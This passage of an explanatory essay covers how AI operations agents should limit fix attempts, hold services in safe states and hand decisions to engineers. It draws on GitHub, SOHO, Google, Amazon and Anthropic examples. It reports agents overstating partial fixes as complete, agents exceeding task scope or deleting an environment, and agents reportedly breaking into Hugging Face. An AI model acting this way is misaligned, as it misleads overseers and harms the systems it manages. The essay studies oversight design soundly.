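If the restart fails too, the most likely explanation is "something else", for which the agent has no fix. The probability that the configuration change is the cause is back up to 35%, but the agent shouldn't repeat the revert, because it would probably fail again for the same reason. The agent should now leave the decision to the engineer.

More attempts also make a lucky recovery more likely. If each wrong fix has a 20% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one appears to work is 49% with three wrong fixes and 89% with ten. Stratus retried at least five times in over 30% of AIOpsLab's problems, but AIOpsLab is a benchmark, where a wrong attempt doesn't harm customers.

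SREGym's results show how much repeated attempts can weaken a repair as evidence that the diagnosis was correct. In runs without noise, Claude Code repaired the system 84% of the time when its diagnosis was correct and 54% of the time when it was wrong. An agent that was 60% sure of its diagnosis at the start could therefore raise its confidence to only 70% after an eventual repair, compared with 87% after a single revert that worked as predicted.

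A reasonable limit is two failed fixes. The agent should stop sooner if a fix makes the outage worse or no remaining fix passes its threshold. This limit will block some repairs that would have worked on the third try. But in SREGym, Stratus needed about twice as many attempts after a wrong diagnosis as after a correct one, so needing a third attempt is a sign that the diagnosis may be wrong.

A program outside the model should enforce the limit. Google requires automatic cut-offs that stop an agent caught in a loop. Its engineers can also use a "red button" to pause every action agents have in progress, block new ones, or withdraw agents' permission to act alone, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues.

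### What Google's AI Operator does after a fix

AI Operator waits for a set time, then stops if the alert has cleared. Otherwise, it investigates again and forms a new plan. Meanwhile, the control program that carries out the mitigation keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether the fix worked. Before any action, this program also confirms that the incident is still open, which should prevent an agent from trying to repair a system that has already recovered.

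The loop therefore has a deadline and a measure of success. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't mention a predicted size for the effect, a list of things that should stay the same, a limit on attempts, or how long the agent waits. If AI Operator stops whenever the alert clears, it could miss a failure that the alert doesn't measure. Google requires agents to record their reasoning and confidence, so adding a prediction to that record would be a small change.

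Google says AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but it doesn't publish how often the first mitigation worked or how often a fault returned after the alert cleared. Public evidence on other companies' agents is also limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviews several agents in production use and notes that every report came from the company that built the agent, without independent replication.

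### Experiments on checking the result

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tested part of this procedure by removing the verification step from a system that repairs its own failures. Costs fell, and the success rate stayed at 99.3% because most of the faults produced explicit error messages. Verification became important with semantic faults, in which an answer can be wrong without causing an error. The tests involved agents using software tools, not live outages, but the same pattern is likely in an outage. A separate check would add little when a failed fix produces an error, and more when every component looks healthy but payments still fail.

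*Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a coding platform that requires agents to declare beforehand what they will change, and rejects any change they didn't declare. The platform also runs the finished application, which revealed three faults that its other checks couldn't detect. But declaring a change doesn't require predicting its effect, so an agent could declare the configuration revert, carry it out exactly, and leave the checkout broken. A dry run has the same limitation if it shows only which settings will change.

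Neither the two experiments nor the tests of Stratus compare agents that state a prediction with agents that don't, so the main argument for writing predictions down is the arithmetic above. Researchers could test whether it helps by giving the same agent the same failures with and without a required prediction, then counting how often it wrongly reports success.

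## Holding the system in a safe state while the cause is unknown

After two failed fixes, or when no fix passes its threshold, the agent must leave the decision to the engineer, but the outage still costs the shop $1,000 a minute. The agent can reduce that loss by putting the service into a degraded but stable holding state. Like a generic mitigation, this takes little diagnosis.

### Four tests for a holding state

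A mode is worth holding in if it passes four tests:

1. It limits the loss, even after counting the cost of entering and leaving it.
2. The service can stay in it for as long as help takes to arrive.
3. It preserves data and the evidence that engineers will need.
4. It has a known exit, which means that someone has worked out how to leave it and what must be true first.

Switching the checkout off completely would fail the first test because the shop would still lose every sale. Disconnecting the order router at Knight Capital would have passed it easily because every extra minute of trading lost so much money.

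The second test depends on how soon someone can respond. A queue that fills in 30 minutes is good enough if the engineer can respond in 20, but not if the engineer is asleep and the next person is an hour away.

### Five ways to hold a service

| Form | What it protects | What it costs | When it stops being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode, in which customers can look but change nothing | Stored data, if the fault might corrupt new entries | New orders and updates | Customers urgently need to change something, such as a wrong delivery address |
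| Shedding load, or rejecting some requests | Service for the remaining customers | The rejected requests | Rejected customers keep retrying, or the rejected requests include urgent ones |
| Freezing deployments | A stable system that engineers can study | Delayed features and fixes | A security patch or the repair itself has to go out |
| Serving stale data from a saved copy | Pages that would otherwise fail | Out-of-date information | Customers act on a price, a stock level or an access right that has changed |
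| Pausing background jobs | Capacity, and data that the jobs would alter | A growing backlog | The queue fills up, its entries expire, or another system needs the results |

A deployment freeze does not help customers who are already affected, so it fails the first test on its own. But an hour's freeze does little harm and keeps a new release from confusing the diagnosis. An agent will usually combine a freeze with another form of hold.

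### GitHub's 24 hours of reduced service

In October 2018, GitHub, where programmers store and share code, chose to run a degraded service for a long time to protect its users' data. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) gives the timeline.

At 22:52 UTC, maintenance work cut the connection between GitHub's network hub on the US East Coast and its main data center there for 43 seconds. Failover software moved the primary databases to the West Coast. The East Coast databases held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, and the West Coast databases then began to accept new changes. Neither side had a complete copy, so GitHub couldn't safely switch back.

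By 23:02, engineers had found that the databases were in an unexpected arrangement. They froze deployments at 23:07. At 23:19 they paused webhooks, which automatically notify other programs of events on GitHub, and GitHub Pages builds, which turn stored files into websites. The team chose to put data integrity ahead of usability and recovery time.

| Time (UTC) | State of the service |
|---|---|
| October 21, 23:19 | Webhooks and Pages builds stop |
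| October 22, 11:12 | The primary databases are back on the East Coast, but many copies are hours out of date |
| 16:24 | The copies have caught up, and GitHub returns to its original arrangement |
| 16:45 | GitHub is working through more than 5 million webhook events and 80,000 Pages builds |
| 23:03 | The backlog is clear and service is normal |

The degradation lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub reported that it lost no user data, though it was still reconciling some changes by hand. One of its busiest groups of databases had only 954 changes that had not reached the West Coast, but going straight back to the East Coast would have put more than 30 minutes of newer changes at risk. GitHub judged that protecting those newer changes was worth the longer disruption. It published no estimate of the harm from either option, so outsiders can't check that judgment.

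Pausing these functions caused problems that GitHub discovered only later. When processing restarted, GitHub's software discarded about 200,000 webhook messages because they had passed a time limit. Engineers then paused the queue again and raised the limit. GitHub also used Pages for its own blog, so the pause delayed its explanation to customers.

Leaving the safe state took much longer than planned. At 06:51, GitHub estimated that recovery would take two hours, assuming the database copies would keep catching up at a steady rate. Instead, they slowed down, then fell further behind as Europe and then the US started work. They caught up only after GitHub added more servers, about nine and a half hours after making the estimate.

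### Safe mode in spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers have thought hard about holding states because help can be days away. NASA's software handbook describes a safe state in which the craft keeps a stable temperature and orientation, gains at least as much power as it uses, can receive commands, and sends a signal to Earth. The craft must be able to stay healthy without immediate commands.

The handbook also includes rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that would suit an online service. A spacecraft's safe state must last as long as the usual gap between contacts, typically 14 days, so that one missed contact isn't an emergency. The spacecraft must also keep detecting and handling faults while in the safe state, because an operator's mistake may have put it there.

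A safe mode can itself be faulty. NASA lost its Lewis spacecraft because of a flaw in the safe mode, which the operators had relied on without proof that it worked.

Controllers lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory after they didn't use the time that safe mode gave them (NASA/ESA, 1998). On the evening of June 24, 1998, a wrong setting made gyroscope B exaggerate the craft's rotation, which triggered safe mode. The controllers corrected the setting but didn't notice that gyroscope A, which safe mode needed to control the craft's roll, had stopped. It had stopped because someone had left a command out of a revised procedure.

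The controllers began to leave safe mode about two hours later, and the craft soon went back into it. Gyroscope A now showed no rotation while B showed some. The team quickly decided that B was faulty and switched it off, although B's reading was correct. They started a second recovery 46 minutes after the second entry into safe mode. The craft entered safe mode a third time, but without a working gyroscope it could not stay stable, and contact ended at 12:43 a.m.

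SOHO's designers had built the safe mode to last at least 48 hours. Each time it entered safe mode, the spacecraft stored its last three sets of readings from before the entry, and the controllers were instructed to look at these before recovery. The readings would have shown that gyroscope A wasn't spinning. A similar shortcut in March had done no lasting harm, which gave the team false confidence.

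The third of the four tests therefore requires someone to look at the evidence as well as save it. The SOHO case also suggests checking, before entering the holding state, that it doesn't depend on the part that may have failed. If the shop's read-only pages come from the suspect database node, they may fail along with it.

Engineers later recovered SOHO, and by December all its instruments were working, but it no longer had a spare roll gyroscope, according to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998).

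Safe mode can cause problems even when it works. The following year, SOHO spent about 21 hours in safe mode, which disturbed its orbit and roll enough to require corrective maneuvers, ESA reported. The Juno probe entered safe mode about an hour before a close pass of Jupiter (SatNews, 2025). It behaved as designed, so its instruments were off for the rest of the flyby.

### The minimal risk condition in automated driving

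An automated car can't wait days for instructions when something fails. SAE International's standard J3016 (2021) defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure, the car might stop in its lane, pull off the road or return to its depot.

An article published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticizes this definition because if the minimal risk condition is whatever the car can manage at the time, the car always achieves it. The article proposes separating the attainable condition from the expected one. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, so the car can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, and the driving system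 has failed to reach it.

If a shop's site has no read-only mode, an operations agent's best option may be to show an error page. The company should record that the system lacked a safe state, rather than count the error page as a successful hold.

Leaving the safe state is also a weak point. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that EU rules allow a fully automated car to leave this state only after the car or an operator confirms that the cause is gone. They find almost no guidance on what to do when the cause remains. A stop on the shoulder can become unsafe as traffic changes, and the operator may have to choose between staying in an unacceptable position and making an unacceptably risky move.

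A software service can leave a safe state more easily than a car can because it can do so gradually. The shop can reopen its checkout to 1% of customers, check their orders, and close it again if the orders fail.

### Services with no harmless state

Many computer services cannot be paused safely because people need them continuously. A spacecraft in safe mode usually loses only observations, and a car stopped on a wide shoulder is in few people's way. But when Rogers's network failed, every minute without emergency calls put people in danger, and stabilizing the network would not have made them safer if it still carried no calls.

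Even cars can harm others by stopping. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of this. In Austin, a stopped car reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in a neighborhood of narrow streets and blocked traffic. Neither incident required a collision. The reports are selected, so they don't show how often stopping does harm.

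An agent can make the same mistake if it measures only the service it looks after. Pausing the shop's background jobs may protect the database and lower the checkout's error rate, but a warehouse that depends on one of those jobs may then receive no orders to pack. The agent has to include losses elsewhere when it applies the first test. If every available state does serious harm, the agent should choose the one with the lowest expected loss and count the time spent in it as part of the outage.

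### What read-only mode does to the decision

Suppose the shop's read-only mode stops new orders but keeps the catalog open, saves customers' baskets in their browsers, and displays a request to return later. Enough customers return to reduce the loss from $1,000 to $300 a minute. Entering and leaving the mode costs $2,000.

Over the 20 minutes before the engineer's fix, the shop loses $6,000 plus the $2,000, or $8,000 in total. That is $12,000 less than the $20,000 it would lose otherwise. In general, holding pays if:

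reduction in loss rate × minutes held > cost of entering and leaving

Here the reduction is $700 a minute, so the mode pays for itself after about three minutes.

Holding also changes which fixes are worth trying. Once the shop is in read-only mode, a correct fix saves only the remaining $6,000, because most of the loss has already stopped. The formula for the action threshold, with a free call to the engineer, then gives 60,000/66,000 for the failover, or about 0.91:

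| | Without holding | In read-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a correct fix now | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Threshold for the revert | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Threshold for the failover | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Threshold for the failover if the engineer is an hour away | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The last row reverses the earlier advice to fail over at 60% confidence if the engineer is an hour away. The agent should instead hold the shop in read-only mode, because an hour in that mode costs $20,000, whereas failing over first costs $32,000 on average, even if the shop enters read-only mode after a mistaken failover.

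Read-only mode makes further checks cheaper but less useful. The three-minute check before a failover costs at most $900 instead of $3,000. Running it while the engineer is on the way cuts the average cost from $12,000 to $5,220 without read-only mode, but only from $3,600 to about $3,250 with it, because waiting for the engineer is already cheap.

The agent should still try the cheap revert before the hold. If it enters read-only mode only when the revert fails, the average cost is 40% × ($2,000 + $8,000), or $4,000, half as much as holding and waiting. Reverting first also makes the result easier to check, because no payments go through in read-only mode and the agent would need test purchases to see whether the revert had worked.

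### When holding becomes a habit

An agent that enters a holding state whenever it is unsure may look careful while avoiding decisions it could have made. In the checkout outage, holding instead of reverting would cost the shop an extra $4,000 on average. The lower loss rate during a hold may also make the incident seem less urgent. If the engineer takes an hour instead of 20 minutes as a result, the hold costs $20,000 and saves nothing.

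Waymo's robotaxis had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, but they sometimes asked for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that these requests piled up and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale, and has since changed the software so that the cars cross more decisively during power cuts.

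The best reply to this objection is to set a deadline when the agent enters the safe state. The agent should record why it is holding, when it expects help, and when the state will stop being safe. The deadline is the earlier of those two times. GitHub could have set one using the time limit on its webhook messages if someone had looked up that limit first.

The agent also needs to know what to do if the deadline passes and nobody has taken over. J3016 describes a default for cars that rely on a human driver as backup, in which the car brings itself to a controlled stop if the driver fails to respond to a takeover request for long enough. A service in a holding state has already stopped, so it needs a different default. The agent could call a second person, check whether the state is still safe, and recalculate the threshold for each fix using the new waiting time. It shouldn't apply a risky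 fix just because time has run out. If the next engineer is an hour away, the agent still needs 77% confidence to start the failover.

Only a person should be able to extend a hold's deadline without new evidence, or the agent could renew it indefinitely. The company can check its records for unnecessary holds. If engineers often end holds by applying a fix that the agent had already proposed, and that fix had passed the threshold for acting at the time, the agent is holding when it should act.

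## Handing the decision to a human who can still judge it

While a checkout is in read-only mode, someone has to decide what to do next. The engineer who answers the call may have been asleep a few minutes earlier, while the agent has already run dozens of queries. If the engineer accepts whatever the agent proposes, the call has delayed the response without protecting the shop against a wrong diagnosis.

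### Approve, choose or take over

An agent can ask an engineer to approve a fix, to choose between several options, or to take over.

The agent should ask for approval when it has one well-defined fix that company policy forbids it to apply alone. The engineer must then judge whether this exact command is right for this machine. The request should include the agent's prediction, so the engineer knows what result to expect if the fix works.

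The agent gives an engineer a better choice when the options put different things at risk. The shop could stay in read-only mode for an hour, which costs $300 a minute, or fail over now and perhaps lose some recent orders. The engineer may know that losing orders would be unacceptable that week. If the agent presents only the option it recommends, the engineer may never consider the other.

The agent should ask the engineer to take over when two fixes have failed or no remaining fix passes its threshold. After that, it can keep reading logs, but it should change the system only if the engineer tells it to, because two parties repairing the same database can undo each other's work.

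A message that says only "checkout failing, please advise" leaves the engineer to work out which of these the agent wants.

### What the message should contain

Suppose the configuration revert and the restart have both failed. The agent might send this at 2:22 p.m.:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Take over the diagnosis |
| Harm now | Read-only mode since 2:21, losing about $300 a minute |
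| Evidence | 90% of payments failed from 2:02; database timeouts; links to the queries |
| Possible causes | Configuration change 35%, memory fault 18%, something else 47% |
| Fixes tried | Configuration revert at 2:10, payment program restart at 2:15; payments kept failing after both |
| Undo plan | A saved copy of the newer settings, and the command that restores them |
| Deadline | 3:15, when customers' saved baskets start to expire |
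| If nobody answers | Call the second engineer at 2:30, stay in read-only mode, do not fail over |

The last row matters because an agent should never treat silence as approval.

How the agent presents this information affects the decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests during simulated office work. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set. For example, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but had built the file from invoice data the user had said not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

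| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

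Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. At the shop, a failover request should therefore include both the command and the fact that the standby is missing the last 40 orders.

Some approval prompts show a command without its effect on the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds this problem in 31 of the 290 reports it analyzes. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

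The evidence can also mislead an engineer who checks it. In tests of one type of network fault, *TriFleetRCA* (2026) found that a diagnostic system named the right cause in all five runs but never cited the right evidence for it. An engineer who followed the citation would have looked at the wrong part of the system. Senja and colleagues interviewed six on-call engineers, who said they check each command in a suggested fix before running it. The agent should therefore make both the commands and the evidence easy to check.

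### Google's autonomy levels and its gateway

Google decides in advance which actions need a person. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What automation does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing, or monitoring only | Investigate, approve and carry out every change |
| L1, assisted | Monitors, investigates and suggests | Approve and carry out the change |
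| L2, partial | Also carries out the change | Approve each plan first |
| L3, high | Also approves its own actions in well-defined scenarios | Handle novel situations |
| L4, full | Plans several steps, adapts them and manages the whole incident | Set the limits, and stop the agent if necessary |

The entry for L0 is vague because, according to the paper's text, people do all the work at that level, but according to its table, monitoring is automated.

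AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. An agent can move up from L2 only for specific kinds of incident, and it first needs a sustained, statistically significant success rate on past incidents whose answers human experts have verified.

The level can also drop during an incident. All of the agent's changes go through the control program that checks drains. If the agent requests to act at L3 but the program detects a high risk score or an unusual state in production, it downgrades the request to L2 and requests an engineer's approval.

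This puts people where a mistake would do the most harm, which is consistent with the threshold formula. But the checks mainly assess how dangerous the action is, so a low-risk fix based on a wrong diagnosis can pass. That is acceptable for a $2,000 configuration revert. The downgrade also tends to send engineers requests when production is already in trouble and they may have little time to read them.

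### A triage agent that leaves the decision to an engineer

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, gives its agent less authority. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the agent, which triages incidents. It is built on Kiro, which reportedly deleted an AWS environment in December 2025. The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. The team can require approval for the rest.

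At 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm went off for a model's responses stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, linking each claim to the query behind it. It had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and only had to type one sentence saying which to pursue.

The choice mattered because the two causes called for different actions. In an incident a week earlier, the agent had also done work that a tired engineer might have skipped. It matched each error to its route through the system and traced 96.5% of the errors to two isolated groups of servers, although the evidence had seemed to point to a capacity shortage across a whole model.

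The links in a finished brief let the engineer check the evidence the agent found, but they don't help the engineer notice what the agent never looked for. The agent partly compensates by putting ambiguous questions to models from three providers and gathering more evidence if the models disagree.

The brief also took much longer than the roughly two minutes Google allows for gathering context before an alert reaches a person. Waiting for it would cost the shop about $13,600, so the agent should call the engineer at the start and finish the brief while the engineer is on the way.

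Both accounts come from the companies that built the agents. Neither gives the share of proposals that engineers rejected or the share of approved proposals that turned out to be wrong.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

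A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are tired, because most commands are harmless. If 3% of commands should be refused, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still approves 97%. To tell careful reviewers from tired ones, a company has to know how many of the approved commands, and how many of the refused ones, should have been refused.

Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic offers as the alternative to these prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

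This is much stronger evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, but it comes from a company arguing for its own classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose database is at risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may examine a whole plan more carefully than a single command. But a user can also reject a safe plan because they want something different.

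In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A company shouldn't take a long run of approvals as evidence that its engineers trust the agent, since they may just want to get on with their work.

Writing rules beforehand doesn't necessarily prevent overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave participants a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who reviewed actions as they came up approved 40.3% of the prompts for actions that went too far. Participants who instead wrote four rules at the start blocked a smaller share of these actions, by 25 percentage points in the initial randomized sample.

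### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An engineer who refuses a fix during an outage has to find another one, which takes a lot of extra effort.

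How often people follow wrong advice varies widely. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions that were difficult for an AI system, people adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the estimated chance of following wrong advice on an easy identification task was 8.3% for cadets at the US Military Academy and 18.2% for the general public.

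*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 assessments by pathology experts, who made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. The advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 cases and to correct a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but the resulting errors seemed larger.

Experts can catch an AI's mistakes in their daily work too. In a security team's deployment, analysts overruled an AI assistant on seven tickets where it had reported an attack. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) classifies one of these as a clear AI error and the other six as matters of judgment. The count leaves out any errors the analysts accepted, so it doesn't show what share they caught.

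None of these people were approving fixes for an outage. The closest field study, *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed eight on-call engineers through 232 incidents. It measured resolution times and edits to the team's written procedures, which don't show whether the engineers noticed wrong suggestions. A company would therefore need to measure how many wrong fixes its own reviewers stop.

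### When a review is worth five minutes

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 200 failovers over several years, 20 of them are wrong, and an engineer spends five minutes reviewing each one. Delaying the 180 correct failovers by five minutes each, at $1,000 a minute, costs $900,000. Each wrong failover the engineer stops saves $60,000.

| Reviewer | Wrong failovers stopped | Saving | Cost of delay | Net result |
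|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 of 20 | $960,000 | $900,000 | $60,000 gained |
| Tired | 2 of 20 | $120,000 | $900,000 | $780,000 lost |

The careful reviewer approves 92% of requests and the tired one approves 99%. These figures assume both approve every correct failover. They also leave out the delay in the other 20 outages, where the engineer has to look for a different fix anyway.

In general, a review pays for itself if:

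share of wrong fixes stopped > (*p* × review minutes × loss rate) / ((1 − *p*) × *C*)

Here *p* is the share of proposals that are right, and *C* is the harm done by a wrong action. For these failovers, review is worth the delay only if the reviewer stops more than 75% of the wrong proposals. For configuration reverts with the same accuracy, no reviewer could prevent enough harm to justify the delay. For rebuilds, stopping 2.3% of the wrong proposals is enough, so even the tired reviewer would be worth the wait.

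Hossain and colleagues' best request format would barely pass the test for failovers, because reviewers who saw it stopped 76% of forbidden requests. But they also refused 14% of permitted ones. If the shop's engineers refused 14% of the right failovers and took another 15 minutes to fix each outage, that would cost about $380,000 more.

The shop can do much better by asking for review only when the agent is unsure. Suppose the agent is well calibrated, and it is 98% sure of 150 failovers and 66% sure of the other 50. Only three of the 150 are wrong, so reviewing them would cost $735,000 in delay and save at most $180,000. Seventeen of the other 50 are wrong. A reviewer who stops 80% of those saves about $816,000, and the delay costs $165,000. Engineers should also get less tired of review requests if they receive 50 instead of 200.

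### Vague replies to an agent

The engineer's reply can also be ambiguous. Someone who has just woken up might type "OK, roll it back" without saying which release or which server.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to vague instructions. It worded each of 69 kinds of software operations task, such as restarting a program or rolling back a release, in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through shared systems. The study tested five combinations of agent and model, none of which had to ask for permission.

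In 56–68% of the runs in which the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The share falls to 27–46% of all runs, including those in which they took no action. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the agents acted, 67.9% of runs were fully correct if the instruction named a unique target, but only 8.6% were if it used the vaguest description, such as "the old one".

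The possible damage made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it could spread. They went beyond the task most often on the systems an operations agent would work with. This happened in 60% of runs involving deployment and traffic and 77% of those involving infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 38% for other kinds of task.

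Most of the models were small, and many of the instructions were deliberately vague, so these rates don't predict how often a leading model would make such mistakes at work. Some of the problem comes from the software around the model. The same small OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own coding tool but in 10.5% of runs in another, where it more often stopped with just a plan or a dry run.

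An approval should therefore apply only to the exact command and target that the engineer saw. If either changes afterwards, the agent has to ask again. A separate program like Google's gateway should also decide whether an action is dangerous enough to need a person, because companies shouldn't rely on the agent to notice.

### Whether agents should respond first

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, wants agents to replace engineers as first responders. He argues that companies limit alerts because human attention is scarce, and so miss early signs of trouble. An agent could investigate thousands of weak signals, fix what it can, and page an engineer only for something new, with the evidence ready. The engineer would mostly approve or reject a proposed repair. Tane is building a product that does this.

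Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents will resolve many incidents. He worries about a complex incident in which the agents keep trying fixes that make it worse, and people join only after several fixes have failed. Those people would then have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and the agents' behavior all at once, perhaps while the agents continued to act. He expects more capable models to be harder to predict, and cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as an example of behavior people would not have expected.

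They disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell when it can't solve a problem. The benchmark results support Hochstein. In Incident-Arena, agents that had made only part of a fix nearly always declared it complete, and an agent won't page anyone about a problem it believes it has fixed.

A company can avoid part of Hochstein's scenario by having a program call the engineer at the start of any serious outage, and by blocking further changes after two failed fixes. The engineer would still have to work out what the fixes did, but there would be only two of them instead of, say, ten. Tane's case is strongest for investigation, where a mistake wastes time but doesn't change the system.

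He also suggests a two-week trial in which an agent with read-only access posts its findings on the noisiest alert before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often an engineer reaches a conclusion the agent missed. The count would be more reliable if engineers wrote down their own conclusions before reading the agent's.

Krafton, the company behind the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, uses AI only to assist its engineers. According to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, Krafton engineer Junghun Kim said that AI can still make wrong judgments during incidents, and that the risk is too high if it takes a critical action that is hard to roll back. Krafton's agents help find causes and draft reports, while people carry out the response.

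Krafton's average repair time has fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Kim credits the company's incident procedures rather than AI, which suggests that a company can shorten outages a great deal without letting agents act alone. Faster engineers also weaken the case for autonomy. If the shop's engineer could fix the checkout in 10 minutes instead of 20, the threshold for a failover would rise from 0.75 to 0.86.

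### Night-time responses and lost practice

The review takes five minutes only if the engineer is already at a keyboard. At night, the engineer might need 15 minutes to wake up, log in and read the agent's message. Delaying the 180 correct failovers that long would cost $2.7 million, while even a perfect reviewer could save only $1.2 million. When 90% of failovers are correct, no review is worth a wait of more than about seven minutes.

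Engineers can do some of the reviewing during the day instead. They could agree that the agent may fail over to the standby at night if its diagnosis passes the threshold, the standby is no more than a few seconds behind, and nobody else is changing the database. A program would check these conditions during the outage and call an engineer if any failed. The engineers would have time to question the plan, but they could overlook a condition that matters.

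*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that automation can leave people responsible for rare, hard cases without the regular work that would prepare them. Suppose eight engineers share 48 incidents a year, or six each. If an agent resolves 90% of them, each engineer handles fewer than one a year, and the remaining incidents will probably be harder than average.

Eric Swanson, a reliability engineer quoted by TechTarget, fears that engineers who hand their work to agents will dull their own thinking. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially when manual work can't keep up. They want engineers to design safety limits and check the agents' training and test data instead. But Google's L3 still depends on people to handle novel situations, and those people may need manual skills to do it. Neither source measures how quickly on-call engineers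 lose skill.

Regular drills would give engineers some of that practice. In some drills, a team can inject a fault into a test system and have an engineer diagnose it without the agent. In others, the agent can propose fixes, including some that the organizers have deliberately made wrong. To decide whether its reviews are worth the delay, the company needs to know what share of these wrong fixes engineers stop, although people who know they are in a drill will probably be more alert than they would be at 3 a.m.
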